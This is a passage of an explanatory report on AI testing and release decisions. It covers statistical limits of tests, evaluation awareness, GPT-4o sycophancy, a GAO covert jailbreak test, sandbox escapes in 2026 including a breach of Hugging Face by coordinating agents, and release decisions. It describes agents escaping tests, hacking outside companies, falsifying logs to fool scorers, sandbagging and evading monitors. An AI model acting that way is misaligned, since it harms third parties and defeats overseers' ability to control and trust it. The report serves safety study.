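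The calculation also depends on assumptions that often fail in practice. Test conversations are rarely independent. If testers write 50 scenarios and have software produce 20 variations of each, and the variations of a scenario all pass or fail together, they have in effect run only 50 tests, and the bound rises to 5.8%. Graders also make mistakes. If an AI model marks the conversations and misses half the failures, the bound doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. Further training can also make the result out of date.

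The most doubtful assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one real conversation in 10,000 is of a kind the testers never thought of, perhaps a month-long exchange with someone who is becoming delusional, and the model handles half of those badly. At 100 million conversations a day, the model would fail 5,000 times daily. The testers could run ten million conversations of the kinds they did think of without seeing one of these failures. Running more of the same tests measures the model's behavior in them more precisely, but doesn't make them more like real conversations.

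The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. Safety testers deliberately pick dangerous requests, which are rare in ordinary use. If only one real conversation in 1,000 resembles the test set, the 0.3% bound applies to 100,000 conversations a day, and the ceiling for that kind of failure is about 300 a day. Estimating the number of real failures from a test result therefore requires knowing how often the tested situation comes up. The developer has to guess that frequency before release and can measure it from its own records afterward.

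### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Test scenarios are often easy to recognise because they are short and tidy, offer an obvious opportunity to misbehave, and lack realistic detail, such as a company with no history and only four employees. A model whose training data include papers about AI testing can learn many of these signs from them.

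Testers can look for evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation seems artificial. This gives a minimum figure, since a model may detect signs of a test without writing about them. If the figure falls, the tests may have become more realistic, or the model may have become less likely to write about the signs it detects.

The damage from evaluation awareness depends on which conversations the model recognises as tests. Suppose it recognises 200 of 1,000 test conversations and always behaves well in those. The other 800 still give a bound of about 0.37%, which is hardly worse than before. But suppose only 50 of the 1,000 conversations gave the model a real incentive to misbehave, and it recognised 40 of them. That leaves ten informative conversations, and the upper bound on how often the model misbehaves when it has such an incentive is about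 26%. The second case is probably more realistic, because scenarios with an incentive to misbehave look the most contrived. A system card that gives only the overall recognition rate would not show the difference.

A model that believes a test is fictional might also behave worse than it would in reality. When models tried to hack outside parties during British government tests, the researchers were not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The same doubt applies to the blackmail results. Readers cannot tell from the percentages alone whether the models that resorted to blackmail were playing along with an obvious story, or whether the models that behaved well had recognised the scenario as a test.

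Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual use, but few such records contain the rare, high-stakes opportunities that worry people most. Telling the model that a scenario is real does not help much either, since a tester might say the same thing. For now, a good alignment result is stronger evidence of safety when the model also lacks the ability to do serious harm, because the argument from inability does not depend on the model's good behaviour.

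### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, but the company began withdrawing it within four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users, not only by flattering them but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

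The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of a user also seemed to make the effect worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

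Before launch, OpenAI's fixed test sets generally gave good results, including those on the model's behaviour. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The warning came from "vibe checks", OpenAI's name for less formal sessions in which experienced staff talk to a new model to see whether it responds sensibly. Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

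OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so nobody could check that impression against a measurement. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and sycophancy was discouraged in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet reached the people who approved releases. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

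OpenAI then launched the update despite a few people's unease, because of the positive signals from users. It later said that this "was the wrong call".

OpenAI's A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. One of the measures is the share of thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. Training that makes a model better at winning approval almost guarantees a good result on that measure, whether or not the answers have improved. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they were independent of the ratings OpenAI had been optimising for.

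The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

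Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and formally treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch. It would do this even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a version early. The company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations in future. It gave no figure for how much sycophancy would stop a release.

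OpenAI does badly by the standard of foreseeability, because it knew of the risk, had a written principle against the behaviour, and had researchers who could presumably have built a test for it. It is less clear that it should have acted on the testers' unease alone, since a company that stops whenever somebody feels a model is slightly off will stop very often. It would have been sensible to delay for a few days and find out what the testers had noticed, and OpenAI mentions no urgent reason to ship.

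OpenAI is admitting its own failure in this account, so the account is fairly reliable on the points that embarrass the company. Its explanation of the cause is harder for outsiders to verify. Public concern about this kind of harm continued after the rollback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on AI sycophancy and OpenAI responded to an article by the journalist Kashmir Hill about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

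### The GAO's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the office to look into malicious uses of AI. GAO published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report dated 16 October.

GAO tested the four most-used platforms as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. With help from experts, it chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran the experiment once per platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

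*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They had decided beforehand to end each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. To check the information, they consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the places the chatbots had suggested. They did not build a device or attack anything.

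Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. All suggested a method and specific targets in a major city. Two gave an exact date and time, and another gave only a season. Safeguards on every platform responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but GAO got past them every time with techniques it described as common. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after the test ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether that was a safeguard or an error.

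The plans had mistakes. One had roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets difficult to see (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). GAO could not verify every step for reasons of safety and time. It used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out a plan based on the information, not that the attack would succeed.

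The test can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO labelled the platforms A to D without identifying them and gave two of them a different task from the other two. Each platform was tested only once, so the test also gives little evidence of how often any particular one would fail. It gives better evidence about the group, since the attack succeeded in all four attempts. If those attempts count as independent samples of one kind of attack, solving *p*⁴ = 0.05, as before, gives a lower bound of about 47% on the success rate. This figure is rough, but it is enough to show that the successes were not flukes.

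GAO demonstrated that the safeguards failed and that experts took the output seriously, but it is harder to say how much the chatbots added. The summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the information was not new, and that the platforms put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. That would save a lot of time, but the four tests did not include people planning the same attacks without a chatbot, as an uplift study would have, so any estimate of the advantage to a real attacker remains an informed judgement.

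The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also tested how chatbots respond to violent requests. It found that eight of the ten it tried helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. Anthropic's Claude was one of the two exceptions, and actively discouraged the user in 76% of responses, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Yet GAO obtained an attack plan from four platforms, including Claude. The two findings are compatible because the campaign group measured how often a chatbot helps over many responses, while GAO measured whether a persistent person can eventually get what he wants. A purchaser who saw only the campaign group's result could easily think that Claude was unlikely to produce an attack plan.

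In its reply to GAO, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and decided that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That is a failure rate of 0.9%. If each response independently had that chance of failing, someone who obtained 100 responses would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one that failed. Responses that are each acceptable may also add up to a plan that no reviewer would accept. For misuse that spans many responses, a developer should count failures by project as well as by response.

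Anthropic told GAO that it took the finding seriously and did not dispute that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content from an AI system, but said it could not verify the results. GAO had kept specific results and model information out of its published report to prevent misuse, although ABC News says GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working diligently to improve safety with each release. All four companies said they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring.

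The results could not have surprised the developers much. Two years earlier, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had reported that commercial developers recognised that their models might be susceptible to attacks despite continuous monitoring. Google objected that the investigators had tested earlier models, which is a fair reason for caution in applying the results to its current ones. But the earlier models were on sale in the spring, when their developers had already judged the safeguards good enough for the public, and the investigators got past those safeguards with less than two days' work on each model.

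## Containing the tests and acting on warnings

The GAO investigators faced the same safeguards as any customer. A developer testing how well a model can hack has to switch many of them off, because refusals and blocked attacks hide what the model can do. During such a test, a capable model has been told to break into something. Everyone else's safety then depends on how well the developer has isolated the test, whether anyone is watching it, and whether that person has the authority to stop it.

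Software that only watches a model and raises an alarm doesn't lower the model's test score, as a filter does, so a developer has little reason to go without it. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but did not do so in the hacking tests that went wrong in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but generally only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

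Small weaknesses in containment become dangerous when a developer runs many agents. In an invented example, if each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out of its test and a developer launches 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is about 86%. One escape is enough to cause serious harm if that agent can tell the others how it got out.

### What should be in place before a test

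Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists detailed precautions that the company drew up after its own models broke into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic now asks every partner that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to these precautions.

The test should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default. The only way out should be the connection to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. A model that can find flaws in other people's software may well find some in the sandbox, so testers should let it attack the sandbox before the test, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should instruct the model to stop and report if it gets out.

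Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. Anthropic treats this as a safety measure because agents that cannot complete a task often look for another way to succeed, which can take them outside the exercise.

The instructions should state which systems the model may attack, and should tell it not to use the internet rather than that it has no internet access. If it is told it has no access but does, it has reason to think that the real websites it reaches are part of the exercise. OpenAI found after its own incident that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. But instructions alone are not enough. The agents in that incident were clearly told to use one particular flaw in each target, and many put enormous effort into getting around that instruction.

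During the test, a monitor should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, end the run if the model leaves the permitted area, and alert a person. The developer also has to decide beforehand who is on duty, what they may stop and who can approve a restart. Otherwise, an engineer who gets an ambiguous alert at night will be tempted to let the test continue, because stopping it would definitely delay colleagues' work, while letting it run only might harm strangers.

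### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. In this test, a model has to exploit a specified software flaw to obtain a hidden string of text. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part and was running with reduced safeguards. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store that was connected to the internet.

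According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

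On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to an agent scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

The agents' traffic brought the store down late on 4 July. On 5 July, staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and other evidence that someone had taken control of the store. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

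Within about a day, agents were back on the internet and had started a new board. On 10 July one of them found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's network. The intrusion continued until 13 July.

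The agents ran code on 41 of the servers Hugging Face uses to process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI on a limited set of questions. Their figures are estimates because they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the records.

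Broken tasks seem to have caused much of this. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to reject flags obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check the agents were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

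### How OpenAI learned that its models were responsible

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and said it did not know which model the agents used. It had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and found that the attacker had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but it found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets.

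OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving its package store. By then agents were breaking further into OpenAI's network, and nothing yet suggested a link with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI staff linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. During its investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same account with the outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes similar events, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI announced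 on 21 July that it was responsible.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but it did so six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect the two.

OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 entries in a store of the company's passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

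### Which warnings called for action

The technical report OpenAI published on 26 August says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying summary says they "should" have. At least two of the warnings should have triggered one.

On 27 June, a tool flagged the agents' activity and OpenAI staff correctly identified the source, but they let the run continue. They overruled a check rather than skipping one. Staff could have seen that something was wrong without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, because agents that were supposed to be isolated were communicating and moving through the network. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) is therefore only partly right that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing.

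The on-call staff's failure to stop the run is partly understandable. A hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert can seem to show only that the test is working. No outside company had reported harm. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons or mention any rule that would have required them to stop the run. But pausing it would probably have delayed the test by a few days at most.

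A pause on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs that started after 7 July, and they got out through a different flaw. If staff had stopped the June run and started another a week later, much the same thing could have happened. A pause would have helped only if it had lasted until somebody understood the message board and why agents were using it.

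The decision to resume testing on 7 July is therefore harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a service shared by many of its tests. It repaired the service and restarted the tests within two days, without working out what the agents' behaviour implied about the next attempt. The leaders handling the incident did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although the staff who answered the June alert had already found it. If OpenAI had kept the hacking tests off until it had connected these facts, the attack of 11 July would not have happened when it did.

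The sighting in late May also called for action, because forbidden internet access breaches the test conditions whatever the agent does with it. The research model was in training then, and OpenAI later found that agents in one of the training runs that contributed to it had shared data without permission increasingly often. Fixing the problem in May might therefore have produced a better-behaved model as well as a safer test. OpenAI could also have used its earlier results to identify the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and removed or at least checked them.

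Other signs look clear only in hindsight. The note of 12 May was one odd file in a store that agents used all the time. OpenAI found the rise in rule-breaking during training only when it went back through millions of records with monitors it had improved for the purpose. Nobody could have known in June which company the agents would attack or which unknown flaws they would find. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that claim also warrants caution because the company now knows what to look for.

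### What Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, and by late September Meta and Google had disclosed similar cases.

| | Outside systems entered | How the models reached the internet | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, and a few accounts on other services | Exploited unknown flaws in the package store | July |
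| Anthropic | Three organisations in the first three incidents; a fourth incident came to light later | A testing partner's environment was open to the internet | July and September |
| Meta | One company | A testing partner's environment was open to the internet | August |
| Google | Three companies | A testing partner's environment was wrongly configured | September |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. At that rate, about 1 in 23,500, a rehearsal of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of showing the problem. Testing the network connection directly before the runs would have been far more reliable. The review also missed a case from January, which Anthropic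 found in August while gathering records for METR.

The testing partner was Irregular, a security company. For one exercise, its engineers invented a company name that turned out to match a real web domain, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but a few targeted the real domain.

Irregular was also Meta's partner. Meta confirmed that its model had exploited a flaw in an outside service after a "misconfiguration" gave it internet access (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites unnamed people who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of them said it had changed the victim's internal systems. According to Shepparton News, Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated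 attack.

Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after a Wall Street Journal investigation (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*). Gemini got into one of the companies by guessing passwords, according to *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the access to a testing partner's mistake.

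Similar trouble can occur when testers deliberately give a model internet access. Axios reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 actions against outside parties by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the case involving Mythos 5, the institute had intentionally put the model online.

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been told they were offline and wrote that the systems they attacked were simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it had relied too much on what the models claimed to believe. It found two kinds of misalignment: reasoning biased towards continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

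The clearest example is Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic reran parts of this episode with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, which Anthropic presented in July as a hopeful sign, but in most reruns that model kept going. The later assessment is more credible because Anthropic ran experiments for it and because it is less flattering to the company.

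### Ordinary security failure or new kind of risk

Much of the Hugging Face incident would be familiar to a security engineer, and on one view OpenAI needed a better-run network. It had given many tests the same login details for a shared service that had a route to the internet. Other people had left working credentials in public view. The security company Elastic said the attack on Hugging Face followed a "familiar" path and that its existing detection rules cover such behaviour. Elastic has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI also concluded that basic measures, such as limiting each program's access to what it needs, remain vital.

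The case for a new kind of risk rests on how the agents used these weaknesses. No person told them to attack Hugging Face. Agents working on separate tasks divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The reasoning OpenAI later published shows that at least some agents knew they were hacking, although early coverage by Fortune (2026) had suggested otherwise. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, "Yet goal solution." A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in.

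Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records in which an agent had disguised a command or altered its result, all in small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but either way developers should collect evidence outside the sandbox, where the agents cannot alter it.

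CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company treats the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security, and this seems right. Fixing the security weaknesses that let the agents out would probably have prevented this attack, but those weaknesses don't explain why agents ordered to exploit one specified flaw went looking for other companies' computers. The distinction between alignment and security failures is clearer in Anthropic's incidents, where the models attacked real systems without having to break out of anything.

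The disagreement matters mostly because it affects what developers should do next. If the problem is mainly poor security, a company can repair its sandbox and resume testing. If capable models tend to look for a way round any obstacle, each new generation will be better at finding flaws the sandbox's designers missed, so a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. Developers should plan for the second possibility, since several previously unknown flaws turned up in one package store within a few weeks.

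### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and locked away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems' security and had red teams attack them. It promised to cut high-risk tests off from the internet, including indirect routes through shared services, and to put two independent network barriers around them. It plans to have its own models attack these defences regularly. It is also expanding its use of training graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

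The company also extended its monitoring of written reasoning to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is developing a system that automatically ends a test if nobody responds, and clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

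The 30-minute rule may be the most useful of these changes, because it makes pausing the default. The alarm of 27 June was real, so the rule would have required staff to pause the run if somebody had classed the alert as severe. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before agents read the company's passwords and keys. The rule's effect depends largely on how OpenAI classifies alerts, and a company in a hurry could define "severe" too narrowly.

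In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino. In October a METR review found gaps in how OpenAI had monitored its internal agents in July, before the company extended that monitoring.

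## Deciding whether to release

The people deciding whether to release a model have to compare its test results with the developer's limits, judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and take responsibility for the remaining risk. A sound decision depends on what they have read, whether anyone has challenged it, and who can overrule them.

### From test results to a decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the decision to release a model starts with two internal documents. The Capabilities Report gives the test scores and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report describes the safeguards against each path to severe harm, the risk that remains, and any notable limits of the information.

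Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose fixes. The group aims to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours attaching conditions to a release over refusing it.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on a release, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that the committee would become an independent body with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, and that management would brief it on the evaluations for major releases.

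OpenAI keeps a record of the reports, the advisory group's decision and its reasons. Employees can ask for a summary, except where the material is highly sensitive. For major releases, the company also promises to publish its test results and its own reasoning. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, so readers of a system card may be unable to tell whether leadership followed it.

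To meet its legal obligations, OpenAI also records why it considers the residual risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This is useful because it gives staff a reason to reopen the decision later. OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a dated list of changes, so readers can separate what the company reported on the day of release from what it added afterwards. One entry, dated nearly three weeks after release, records an update to some of the alignment tests.

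### How a safety case works

A safety case sets out the reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a product is safe, so that other people can challenge it. A list of good results leaves readers to work out that reasoning themselves. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI training, but concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as in those industries.

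Suppose a developer wants to sell a coding agent that edits customers' software. The safety case begins with a claim, which should be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. The developer might claim that when business customers use the agent on their own code, it will destroy or leak data without permission in fewer than one task in a million (an invented figure). This claim covers only that product and that use, so it would not apply to the same model connected to a hospital's patient records.

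The harm can happen only if the agent attempts something destructive that nobody asked for, the monitor misses it, and the agent has enough access to carry it out. The developer then argues that each of these is uncommon and that all three together are very rare.

The evidence has to support each step. The agent made no such attempt in 30,000 realistic test tasks, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000. Staff planted 1,000 destructive actions in the agent's records, and the monitor missed 50 of them, or 5%. In about 10% of tasks, customers give the agent passwords to live data, and in the rest it works on a copy. Multiplying the three gives:

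1/10,000 × 5% × 10% = 1 in 2 million

The estimate is within the limit, but the developer still has to list the known gaps. The multiplication assumes that the three failures are unrelated, but customers who hand over live passwords may also set the longest and hardest tasks, where an agent has the most reason to take a shortcut. Staff wrote the planted actions, and an agent that hides what it is doing may be harder to catch. If the monitor misses half of the real attempts, the estimate rises to 1 in 200,000, which is five times the limit.

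The developer might respond by withholding live passwords unless a customer asks for them. If that cuts the share of tasks with live access from 10% to 1%, even the pessimistic estimate falls back to 1 in 2 million. The case should also include conditions for its expiry, such as the agent getting a new tool or the monitor missing a real attempt. Somebody should also question the limit. If customers run ten million tasks a week, a limit of one failure in a million still allows ten customers a week to have their data lost or leaked.

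OpenAI's framework lists the claims such an argument can use. The developer can argue that malicious users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the concern is a misaligned model, the developer can argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably behaves well, that oversight would stop it, or that it lacks the access to do damage.

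The people who wrote a safety case are badly placed to see what is missing from it. For training runs, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines therefore call for a dissent report, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. A member of another team looks for gaps in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must reply. In the example, a good dissenter would probably have examined the planted actions first.

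### Ways to release a model, or hold it back

A full release makes sense if the model cannot do serious harm, or if its safeguards have held up against skilled attackers. It brings the benefits to the most people and lets the developer learn quickly how the model behaves in real use. Publishing the weights as well is much harder to justify for a dangerous model, because the developer cannot recall them or repair the safeguards in other people's copies.

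Stronger safeguards let a developer sell a more dangerous model to the public, but they also inconvenience honest users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Releasing a model only to vetted users lets security researchers do work that a public filter would have to block. Anthropic offers both public and vetted access to a single underlying model. According to its November 2026 launch announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI staged access within a single product, limiting Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before extending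 them to more defenders.

The split between Fable and Mythos is a sensible way to limit misuse if the filters work and the vetting is careful. A user who bypasses Fable's filters gets something close to Mythos. Vetting protects much less against misalignment, because an agent can exceed its instructions while working for an honest customer. Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line, published its malicious software package during a test whose operators meant no harm.

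Delaying a release is worthwhile if the developer uses the time to fix a fault, gather better evidence or let others prepare. Otherwise, it only postpones the same risk. Cancelling is better when the fault lies in what the model has learned and no external safeguard can reliably contain it. The developer's staff may still be using a model whose release was cancelled, so the company also has to decide whether to restrict or stop internal use.

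### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattacks. The rating was provisional on 7 August 2026 and became final on 1 September. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but on 18 August it said its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some training and testing of GPT-6 Astra continued under stricter controls. The large run restarted on 28 August, and Astra went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning about its cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because it believed its guardrails prevented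 the kind of misbehaviour that would require one.

The delay did produce better safeguards. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it could not solve the problem. Sol did so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But a 91.5% refusal rate is not enough on its own, because an attacker with 20 independent tricks of the same quality would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals. The filters and account monitoring behind those refusals therefore matter a lot.

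Monitoring had also become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to incriminate itself there. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol, but this is less reassuring than it appears because a model that reveals less may collect fewer flags even if it behaves no better.

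OpenAI replied in the same document that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. That makes the release defensible, though on 1 September OpenAI had already concluded that the safeguards were sufficient while a new round of attacks on them was still under way.

The second decision came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal had first reported the decision earlier that day. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially in work without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head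 of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

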